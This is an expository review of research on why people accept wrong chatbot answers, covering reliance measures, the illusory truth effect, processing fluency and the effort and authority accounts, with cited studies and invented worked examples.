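# Fluent and confident chatbot answers as a cause of overreliance

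## What overreliance on a chatbot answer is and how it is measured

Overreliance on a chatbot means accepting its answers when they are wrong. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another, and people ask it about symptoms, contracts, computer code and homework. Its wrong answers usually read just like its right ones, with clean grammar, an assured tone and often supporting reasons. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suspect that users take these features as signs of reliability. But people might also accept a wrong answer because checking it is a chore or because they think the source is an expert, in which case these features would matter much less. To test these explanations, an experimenter has to decide what counts as accepting an answer and which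 of the features to study.

### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Overreliance on automated advice is older than chatbots. A decision aid is a system that gives advice, an alert or a classification but leaves the final decision to a person, such as a collision alarm in a cockpit or software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. People who work with such aids sometimes follow them instead of searching for and weighing the evidence themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A classic example is a pilot who shuts down an engine because a warning light came on, without checking the gauges that contradict it.

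Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's output, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. The two often occur together, but someone with ten minutes to a deadline may paste in a chatbot's paragraph while thinking it is probably poor. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that drive reliance. So even a carefully worded questionnaire about trust does not measure reliance.

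Overreliance is accepting an aid's output when it is wrong. Some researchers also include handing over decisions that a person ought to make alone. The narrower sense is the one that experiments can score, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. The opposite failure, underreliance, is rejecting an output that was right. It gets less attention, but any measure that ignores it will be misleading.

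Two other terms describe how well people avoid both of these failures. Discrimination is how well a person tells the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A person who is right 70% of the time when they feel 70% sure is well calibrated. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a person who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and is 80% confident in every answer, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

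### From a label to a paragraph

Most of the older aids gave a narrow output, such as an alarm, a category or a number. The wave of studies on AI advice that began around 2020 still mostly used systems that predict one label from a short list, which participants either accepted or rejected. Errors could already look like correct outputs in older aids, since a false alarm is as loud as a true one. But a paragraph gives readers much more to respond to. It may contain six claims, of which the reader adopts two, and the wording of each claim conveys some degree of certainty, whether or not anyone intended it.

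A chatbot can also reply that it does not know, and models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to the factual questions it fails to get right. In October the rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong, because *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind the test, divides wrong answers by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. The rates also do not measure tone. The test prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints, asks for the bare answer with no explanation,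 and a wrong answer would count the same whether it was worded hesitantly or confidently.

Tone and the rest of style need separate handling, and "fluent" is a poor word for the job because writers use it for at least three different properties of a text. Take a wrong answer to the question of when the Suez Canal opened (it was 1869):

- The Suez Canal opened in 1871.

Now change one property at a time.

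- Ease of reading: The year of the opening to ships of the canal at Suez was 1871.
- Expressed confidence: I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1871.
- Amount of explanation: The Suez Canal opened in 1871. Digging began in 1859 and took twelve years, because a dispute over forced labour held up the work.

A clumsily worded version of an answer makes the same claim with the same certainty but is harder to take in. Experimenters can get a similar effect by using a faint typeface and leaving the words unchanged. They aim to change processing fluency, the felt ease with which a person takes in and understands something.

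Expressed confidence is how sure the wording makes the speaker sound. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" lowers it, and a strengthener such as "definitely" raises it. The original sentence is a plain statement with neither, but Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, report that readers interpret plain statements as confident.

The extra sentence in the explained version makes the date more believable by giving background to it. But it also makes the error easier to spot for anyone who remembers that the digging took ten years. An explanation might therefore raise or lower acceptance of a wrong answer, depending on who reads it.

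In practice, the three properties are hard to separate. A hedge adds words, and an explanation adds many more and may also make the speaker sound more confident. An experiment that compares a long, confident answer with a short, doubtful one can show that the combination affects reliance, but not which property caused the effect.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, which is how often people's final answers match the answer they were shown. But people can agree with a chatbot without relying on it, for example if they already believed that a canal opened in 1871 before the chatbot gave that date.

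Switching deals with this by asking for an answer first, then showing the advice, then asking again. Researchers count the share of people who change over to the advice. For numerical questions they use a finer version, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. This method is somewhat unrealistic. People often turn to a chatbot because they have no first answer, and asking them to commit to one beforehand may make them more likely to defend it.

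Rated confidence is a third measure. After each question, people rate how sure they are, typically from 0 to 100, and the experimenter compares the ratings with the share of questions they got right. This reveals poor calibration, but a confidence rating is a report of a feeling, and two people can feel equally sure and differ in whether they act.

Researchers can also record whether people open the sources, search elsewhere or ask a follow-up question. Liu and colleagues planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and logged the clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting of 77 people who used it to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who let more of the errors into their final work copied and pasted more, and often skipped the careful first reading of the task. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot further questions but still accepted the error, so a follow-up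 question is weak evidence of checking. The study design also encouraged reliance, because the researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits under which they would need it. Researchers can use behaviour logs to identify what accompanies overreliance, but not what causes it.

Still, they make a good case for watching the process. They point out that counting final answers cannot distinguish a sensible decision to rely on a tool from blind compliance.

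### Why more agreement proves nothing by itself

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the same group of people could see them in any of three styles. In the plain style, they accept 48 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. A polished style makes every answer more appealing. An informative style adds doubt mainly where the chatbot is wrong. A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

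| | Plain | Polished | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 48 (60%) | 64 (80%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) |
| All answers accepted | 52 | 72 | 66 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 40 points | 40 points | 70 points |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 64 | 76 | 82 |

Total agreement rises under both new styles, from 52 to 72 with the polished style and from 52 to 66 with the informative one, so a researcher who counted only total agreement could not tell the two styles apart. The polished style raises both acceptance rates by 20 points, which leaves discrimination unchanged, while the informative style greatly improves discrimination.

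If we count only the wrong answers people accepted, polish doubled overreliance, from 4 errors to 8. But this count leaves out the right answers. People also accepted 16 more of those when the style was polished, and good decisions rose from 64 to 76. The polish simply moved people closer to accepting everything, which would result in 80 good decisions out of 100 with this chatbot.

Whether the polished style helps overall depends on two facts outside the experiment: how often the chatbot is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the chatbot were right only 20 times in 100, the same acceptance rates would give 76 good decisions under the plain style and 64 under the polished one. In the experiment, the polished style led people to accept 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. It therefore does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as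 rejecting a right one, which could easily be the case in medicine.

An experiment on answer style needs both right and wrong answers in each style, and has to report how often people accept the right answers and how often they accept the wrong ones. If the gap between the two rates shrinks, the style has made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas if both rates rise together, it has made them more accepting overall. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar measure for chatbots, a curve that plots how often people rely on answers against how often the answers are correct.

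### What the mere presence of an answer does

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on the effect of having a chatbot answer at all, rather than the effect of its style. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could reply "I don't know". Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

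In the experiment with the largest difference, people without the chatbot declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In the other four experiments, without money at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from between 17% and 36% to between 1% and 6%. It made little difference whether people had to request the advice or it appeared automatically beside the question.

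People answered more often with the chatbot available but were correct less often. Across the experiments without money at stake, they were correct 27.5% of the time on their own and 9.2% with the chatbot. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those without the chatbot gave an average rating of 29.6 and got 28% right, which is close to perfect calibration, though the comparison is rough because they were not asked for a probability. Those with the chatbot gave an average rating of 75.9 and got 10% right.

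Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When they earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and could say "I don't know" at no cost, they consulted the chatbot less often and were right more often, but they still hardly ever declined to answer. In the first experiment with these payments, the published averages imply that people with the chatbot lost about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for people without it.

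Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the collapse of "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because although the researchers knew the advice was bad, the participants had no track record to judge it by, and the published procedure mentions no feedback along the way. Someone whose chatbot had usually been right about films could reasonably expect it to be right again. The researchers' own check found that newer models often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. Since nearly all the advice was wrong, the design covers only the bottom half of the 100-answer table, so it measures overreliance but not discrimination.

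The paper also suggests that participants may have relied on the fluency of the replies instead of evaluating them. Its experiments do not settle this, and its discussion lists trust in the AI and a smaller perceived downside to committing to an answer as other possible explanations. The stored replies were all one or two sentences long and rarely hedged. No participant saw the same wrong answer written clumsily, introduced with doubt, or given as a single word.

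## Processing fluency and the evidence that people take ease for truth

Long before chatbots, psychologists developed a theory that people judge whether a claim is true partly by how easy it is to take in. They worked mostly with trivia statements and typefaces, but their theory is the source of the idea that smooth prose could make an error believable. There is strong evidence that repeating a statement makes it more believable. The evidence is much weaker for clear print and for simple wording, which is the factor a chatbot controls.

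### Kinds of ease

Processing fluency, the felt ease of taking something in, has several sources. Perceptual fluency comes from the senses. Dark ink is easier to read than pale ink, and a clear voice is easier to follow than one on a crackling phone line. Linguistic fluency comes from the words and their order. A short, common word takes less effort than a long, rare one. Retrieval fluency is how easily a person recalls something. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, also list conceptual fluency, which arises when something a person has just read or heard has brought the relevant ideas to mind.

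A chatbot's answer usually appears on the same screen, and in much the same typeface, as everything else a person reads. It differs mostly in how easy its language is to process. But experimenters have mainly studied how text is printed and how often it is repeated, which they can vary without changing what a sentence claims or how confident it sounds.

### How ease could pass for truth

Suppose someone who does not know when the Suez Canal opened reads that it opened in 1871. According to the theory, four things then happen:

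1. The sentence is easy to take in, perhaps because the words are plain or because the reader has met the claim before.
2. The reader feels this ease, often as no more than an absence of effort.
3. The reader does not notice what caused it.
4. The reader treats the feeling as evidence about the claim.

Familiarity probably links the feeling of ease to the judgement of truth. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, point out that people correctly expect familiar material to be easier to process than new material. So when a claim is easy to process, they infer that they have met it before. If they have, other people may well believe it, which is some reason to think it is true.

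Treating ease as a sign of truth is often sensible. In an invented example, a person reads 100 claims on subjects they know little about, 60 true and 40 false. True claims tend to be repeated more and to fit better with what the person already knows, so 45 of the true claims feel easy, compared with 10 of the false ones. If the person believes the easy claims and rejects the others, they will be right 75 times out of 100. If they believe everything, they will be right 60 times. The rule fails when ease comes from something unrelated to truth. If good lighting and large print made all 100 claims feel easy, a person following the rule would accept all 40 false ones. A chatbot that words its errors as smoothly as its correct answers could have the same effect.

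If people learn this rule from experience, they should be able to unlearn it. In one of the three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, people went through a learning phase in which easy statements tended to be false, and afterwards they rated easy statements as less true. Another experiment used colour contrast in the learning phase and repetition in the test, and the reversal carried over. This is good evidence that easy-to-read print and repetition produce a similar feeling, because a lesson about colours contains no information about repeated statements. Other researchers have had less success getting such lessons to carry over from one source of ease to another.

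### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first experiment on repetition and belief in 1977. Hassan and Barber (2021) describe its design in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. Over three sessions, people judged plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). In the second and third sessions, half the statements were repeated and half were new. People rated the repeated statements as more truthful with each session, and the rise was as large for false statements as for true ones.

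Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and many have since reproduced it. Knowing the right answer gives surprisingly little protection. Repetition makes people more inclined to accept that the leopard is the fastest land animal, even if they know that it is the cheetah. Further repetitions strengthen belief, but by rapidly shrinking amounts. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and asked for truth ratings a week later. In the first experiment, the 51 people in the final sample gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.49 on a six-point scale and new ones 3.76. The largest increase came from seeing a statement for the second time.

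Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) fixed their methods and analysis in advance, which makes *The Trajectory of Truth* one of the more trustworthy single studies. They analysed data from 567 people, whom they tested immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. Across the four delays, repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point truth scale and new ones 4.14. The difference shrank as the delay grew. The fluency theory predicts this, since a statement read a minute ago should be easier to process than one read last month, but so does the theory that people simply recognise the statement.

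*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary of this research. It combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants, published between 1977 and 2025. After correcting for bias, it estimates the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). A g of 1 is roughly one standard deviation, so if ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would be rated truer than about 64% of new ones. The effect on any single claim is small, but it could add up over many claims.

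The correction matters because small studies had reported unusually large effects, a typical sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate many missing statistics, but the estimated effect only ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 between their least and most favourable assumptions. Results varied widely between studies, partly because of what people did when they first encountered a statement. Judging its truth at that point, or seeing it clearly labelled as true or false, can weaken the later effect.

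All of this research concerns repetition rather than prose style. The figure of 0.37 comes from comparing statements people had seen before with ones they had not. None of the comparisons was between a polished and a clumsy version of the same claim, so the meta-analysis does not measure how much more believable good writing makes an error.

Repetition may also make statements seem true partly for reasons other than ease of processing. According to the referential theory, reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between its parts, such as "capybara" and "marsupial". The statement then seems true because it fits with what is in memory, although it may also become easier to process as a result.

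Mikell and Powell tested whether reading a statement has effects that ease of processing could not produce. One of their statements was the false claim "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986," which implies that the space shuttle Columbia could not have broken up over Texas in 2003 with a crew on board. If reading the claim only made it easier to process, it should not make anyone doubt the Columbia accident. Yet in three preregistered experiments with about 1,000 people in total, earlier statements changed how true people found other statements that followed from them or conflicted with them. Mikell and Powell also describe an earlier experiment in which people responded faster to statements that contradicted what they had read than to entirely new ones, but rated the contradictions as less true, so greater ease went with less belief. Some of the repetition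 effect is therefore probably ordinary belief change, which would not yet have happened in a reader seeing a fluent sentence for the first time.

### Print colour and wording

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used no repetition and varied only how visible the text was. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to see against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. Students judged the less visible statements true at about chance level, and the more visible ones significantly more often.

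This is the cleanest kind of evidence for the theory, because a change of colour adds no information and leaves no memory of an earlier reading. But the effect was small, at about d = 0.13, which is around a third of the corrected figure for repetition (d and g are on much the same scale).

The effect of perceptual fluency on truth judgments may also be smaller than earlier studies suggested, or absent. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies of colour contrast. People read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not rate them as more true. Because contrast did make reading easier, this result counts more heavily against the theory that people take ease for truth than if contrast had not affected reading at all. After combining their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis,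 they concluded that the effect of contrast might be less robust than researchers had thought.

Experiments on wording are closer to the case of chatbots. Song and Schwarz cite one in which people were more likely to accept a saying as true if it rhymed ("woes unite foes") than if it made the same point without a rhyme. A rhyme makes a sentence easier to process, but it also makes the sentence sound like a proverb, and people may believe proverbs because they assume proverbs are based on generations of experience.

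Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 paper *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* reports the best-known experiments on needlessly difficult vocabulary. He replaced words in application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus, and in another experiment compared a simpler and a more complicated translation of a passage by Descartes. Readers judged the author less intelligent when the wording was harder, even when they knew the author was Descartes.

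These results count against the common belief among students that long words make a writer look clever. They are weaker evidence that people take ease for truth, because Oppenheimer asked readers to rate the author, not to judge whether the claims were correct. The thesaurus method also often picks a word that is slightly wrong, so readers may have marked the author down for bad writing rather than for the effort of reading it.

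### Misleading questions and hard fonts

Ease might also cause errors by making people less careful. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Song and Schwarz tested whether a hard-to-read font would help people notice the mistake. They warned all participants that some questions might be faulty and told them to answer "can't say" to those. One group saw the questions in black Arial and the other in grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting.

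In the first experiment, with 32 students, 88% fell for the Moses question in the easy font and 53% in the hard one. The share who correctly answered "can't say" was 6% with the easy font and 40% with the hard one. In a second experiment, 60 students were asked what had swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, although the person swallowed was Jonah. The share answering "whale" or "fish" was 47% with the easy font and 23% with the hard one.

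Song and Schwarz also asked a question that contained no error, which was what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, the share of correct answers ("Switzerland") fell from 88% with the easy font to 53% with the hard one. In the second, it fell from 63% to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance.

| First answer that comes to mind | Easy font | Hard font |
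|---|---|---|
| "Two" (wrong), first experiment | 88% | 53% |
| "Switzerland" (right), first experiment | 88% | 53% |
| "Whale" or "fish" (wrong), second experiment | 47% | 23% |
| "Switzerland" (right), second experiment | 63% | 50% |

In the first experiment, the hard font made students less willing to go with whatever came to mind first. This prevented as many right answers as wrong ones, so discrimination did not improve. The second experiment looks somewhat better for the hard font, but that may be luck, since it had one question of each kind and 30 people per group. Song and Schwarz argue that the lost right answers support their theory. If a hard font only made people read more attentively, they should have done no worse on the question about Switzerland. A drop makes more sense if the text felt unfamiliar and led them to doubt their answers.

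A more famous 2007 experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre suggested that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Students who read the problems in a normal font solved an average of 1.90, and those who read them in a small, grey, slanted font solved 2.45.

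The finding that hard-to-read fonts help people solve math problems did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.43 problems in a normal font and 1.42 in a hard-to-read one. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit. Meyer and colleagues traced that benefit to one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and only 4 of 20 solved in the normal one. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students had solved the same problem, so the original normal-font group seems to have been unusually weak by chance.

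Careful thought can help only people who have the skill to solve the problem, and Meyer and colleagues found no sign that hard fonts helped even them. They gave people hints that the tempting answers were wrong and looked at the 2,145 who could then solve all three problems. Before the hints, this group had averaged 2.46 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard one. In the four experiments that recorded time, people took slightly longer with hard fonts, 53 seconds compared with 50, but did no better.

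They also put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. Of those who read it in the normal font, 69% answered "two", compared with 66% of those who read it in the hard one, a difference that could easily be chance. Unlike in Song and Schwarz's experiments, nobody warned these people to look out for faulty questions, so a hard font might still help someone who is already suspicious. But the sample was almost six times as large as those of Song and Schwarz's two experiments combined, and most people reading a chatbot's answer haven't just been warned about trick questions.

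These failures do not refute the whole theory, because the maths problems test only whether difficulty makes people think harder, not whether ease makes a statement seem true. But the failures do make it doubtful that people would catch more of a chatbot's errors if its prose were harder to read.

Text that is hard to read can even push people towards shortcuts. *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments in which people chose between a product with better features and one that had only a well-known brand, a favoured country of origin or a recommendation behind it. In the largest experiment, whose 1,807 participants had a chance of winning the coffee grinder they picked, 54.2% chose the better-known brand when the text was easy to read and 64.4% chose it when the text was hard to read.

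The wording of the task mattered. In another experiment, hard-to-read print doubled the share of people who preferred to buy a recommended toaster, from 19.9% to 40.4%. When others had to say which toaster had the better features, the share who picked the recommended one rose only from 9.9% to 15.9%, which could be due to chance. Mohsenin and Munz suggest that people take shortcuts when a good enough choice will do, but not when there is one right answer. People use chatbots for both kinds of task, such as finding the exact date of a contract deadline or just a decent restaurant. When someone is choosing a restaurant, clumsy prose could conceivably make them rely more on the chatbot's reputation.

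### When people notice the cause

If people misread ease because they do not know where it comes from, telling them the source should weaken the effect. Psychologists call this discounting. Mohsenin and Munz tested it in one of their experiments, with 602 people. Of those who read an easy font, 18.0% chose the product with worse features but a superficial advantage, compared with 34.5% of those who read a hard font. A third group read the hard font after a warning that it would make the text harder to read, and 24.5% of them chose that product. Both hard-font groups read the same font, so the warning must have changed how people interpreted the difficulty.

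Oppenheimer found an even stronger reaction when he gave some people a normal copy of a text and others a copy from a printer that was obviously low on toner. The people with the low-toner copy rated the author as more intelligent. They seem to have overcorrected for the poor print.

In both experiments, the difficulty had an obvious outside cause. Ease is less likely to attract attention, because a reader who has no trouble with a text has no reason to wonder why. Even when people know the source of ease, they do not always connect it with their judgement. Hassan and Barber told participants at the start that some statements would appear more than once, but they still gave repeated statements higher truth ratings a week later. It would be easy to tell chatbot users that the answers are fluent by design, but harder to predict whether they would then discount the fluency, because the wording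 of an answer, unlike toner, is part of the answer.

### Ease by comparison

People may respond less to how easy something is than to whether it is easier than they expected. In *Relative Processing Fluency* (2015), Wänke and Hansen compare this to lifting a barbell that turns out to be made of light plastic. The barbell is startling because it is lighter than expected, whereas someone who expects an object to be light hardly notices its weight. A change is easier to detect than a steady state and more likely to mean that something in the surroundings is different.

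In one experiment, people read out a list that included real words such as "bottle" and invented words such as "phrawg", which sounds like "frog", and said which items they had seen earlier. They took longer to process the invented words than the real ones, but they were more likely to believe, wrongly, that they had seen the invented words before. "Phrawg" looks unpronounceable but turns out to be easy to say, and people apparently mistook this surprise for recognition.

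Two studies suggest that ease makes a statement more believable only when some statements are easier to process than others. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported in 2008 that high-contrast print made a statement more believable only if the preceding statements had a different contrast. Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke found in 2009 that people rated repeated statements as truer when these were mixed with new ones, but not when every statement on the list was a repeat. If the same holds for prose, a chatbot whose answers are all equally smooth might gain little credibility from that smoothness, except by comparison with other things its users read.

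A 2010 meta-analysis by the same four researchers also points in this direction. The repetition effect was d = 0.53 when old statements were compared with new ones in the same test, and d = 0.39 when people's ratings of the same statements were compared before and after repetition. Wänke and Hansen conclude that a mixed list both raises belief in the old statements and lowers belief in the new ones. But another possible reason for the gap is that before-and-after comparisons require people to judge each statement the first time they see it, which can itself weaken the illusory truth effect.

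The 2008 result on print contrast is now in serious doubt. Aktepe and Heck ran two studies as a conceptual replication of it, showing blocks of low-contrast statements followed by a sudden switch to high contrast, or the reverse. The switch had no more effect on truth ratings than the contrast itself. The 2009 result on mixed lists concerns repetition, so these studies do not cast the same doubt on it. Wänke and Hansen accept that the level of ease may matter as well as the change. They note that a hard-to-read font is usually also harder to read than expected, so experiments that compare an easy font with a hard one cannot separate the effect of the level from that of the change.

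## What effort, authority, anchoring and fluency each predict

Suppose a tenant who plans to move out uploads her 20-page lease to a chatbot and asks how much notice she has to give. The chatbot replies, "You have to give 30 days' notice," but the lease requires 60. Four accounts of overreliance offer different reasons why she might accept the wrong answer. She may think reading 20 pages is more trouble than it is worth (effort). She may assume that the chatbot understands leases better than she does (authority). Seeing the number 30 may pull her own judgement towards it (anchoring). The sentence may feel true because it is easy to take in (fluency).

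Several of these processes could operate at once, and they all lead to the same mistake. But they imply different effects from making the chatbot's answer easier to read, more confident or better explained.

### Effort

According to the effort account, people accept advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. Psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described automation bias in 1996, attributed it partly to people using the machine's advice as a shortcut instead of searching for information.

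*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Mosier, describes an experiment in which students flew a simulated plane. They watched gauges and a map while an automated aid signaled when to press certain buttons. They were told that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

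The students could have caught each error by looking at another part of the screen. They knew that the gauges were more reliable than the aid, so they probably failed to look because they were busy steering, not because they were deferring to the better expert. In a second experiment, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not reduce these errors, and neither did telling students that they had to check. The effort account can explain this, since a reminder does not make checking easier or the consequences of a mistake worse.

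Skitka then studied what people do when they cannot miss the conflicting evidence. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. Overall, they did not favour the computer, and neither did students in similar studies about a car and a nuclear plant. Skitka concludes that people who follow bad advice have usually failed to check it, rather than checked it and dismissed what they found. The studies do not fully support this conclusion, because someone who defers to experts has no reason to favour the computer after reading that the gauges are equally reliable.

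Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed the effort account into an explicit comparison of costs and benefits. They state it in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. A person checks an answer if

p × d × L > c

where p is how likely they think the answer is to be wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of the check. Suppose the tenant thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is wrong, expects that reading the lease would reveal an error 90% of the time, and would lose $1,000 by giving too little notice. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $45 to her. If it would take an hour that she values at $60, she will accept the answer unchecked.

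Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route as an explanation, either highlighted on the maze or written in words ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

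Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as the account predicts, because larger mazes take more work to check. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Written directions did not reduce overreliance at any size. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last study, people were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for a written one, which suggests that they value saved effort.

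This is good evidence for the effort account, especially since Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust in the AI constant. But a highlighted route makes errors unusually easy to see, because any error appears as a line through a wall. A chatbot can explain a wrong answer without any such visible flaw, and its explanations are usually prose, like the written directions that made no difference.

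Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effects of time and money with an actual chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven questions like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

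In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have come up with the tempting wrong answer by themselves. Accuracy is a better measure. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of answers right. People with access to one, whether or not they consulted it, got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong.

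If people skip checks to save effort, they should follow more wrong answers when time is short. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per question and others unlimited time. Among those who consulted the chatbot, 72.3% followed its wrong answers under the time limit, compared with 74.6% without it. But the time limit also reduced how often people followed right answers, from 80.3% to 67.4%, so some may have run out of time to use the chatbot's reply. That possibility weakens the result as evidence against the effort account. Across all the experiments, people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases under time pressure, about 12 percentage points less than without it.

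The third experiment offered some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35, so these people were much better at telling them apart. However, the design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Money makes checking more worthwhile, while the feedback also showed people that the chatbot was often wrong, which should weaken its authority.

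The film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about payment, since participants apparently got no feedback along with it. Paying people made them more likely to override the chatbot's bad advice, but had no meaningful effect on the accuracy of people without a chatbot. So the money seems to have changed how people treated the advice, rather than how well they could answer on their own.

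The effort account predicts that a tenant will check a more readable answer a little more often and accept fewer errors, because the answer is slightly easier to compare with the lease. For a one-sentence answer the difference would be tiny, because nearly all the work lies in reading the lease. Confident wording doesn't change the effort of checking or the consequences of a mistake, so it matters only if it makes an error seem less likely and a check therefore seem needless.

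An explanation can make a user more or less likely to check an answer. Suppose the chatbot adds, "Clause 14 covers this, and 30 days gives the landlord time to find a new tenant." The reference to clause 14 cuts the check from an hour to ten minutes, which the tenant values at $10. A check is worth $45 to her, so she looks and finds the real figure. But the remark about the landlord makes 30 days sound reasonable. If the explanation lowers her estimate of the chance of an error from 5% to 1%, a check is worth only $9 to her, which is less than the $10 her time is worth, so she will skip it.

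This flexibility is a weakness because an account that can explain either result after the fact predicts neither. It yields a prediction only if experimenters separately measure how long a check takes and how likely people think an error is.

The effort account also doesn't explain why people who skip a check would feel sure of the answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence higher on average (77.0%) than people without it (65.3%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

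### Authority

According to the authority account, people accept advice because they believe the source has more expertise than they do. Many people already see computers this way. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in stated trust in AI. However, they measured trust after the questions, so using the chatbot may have affected people's ratings.

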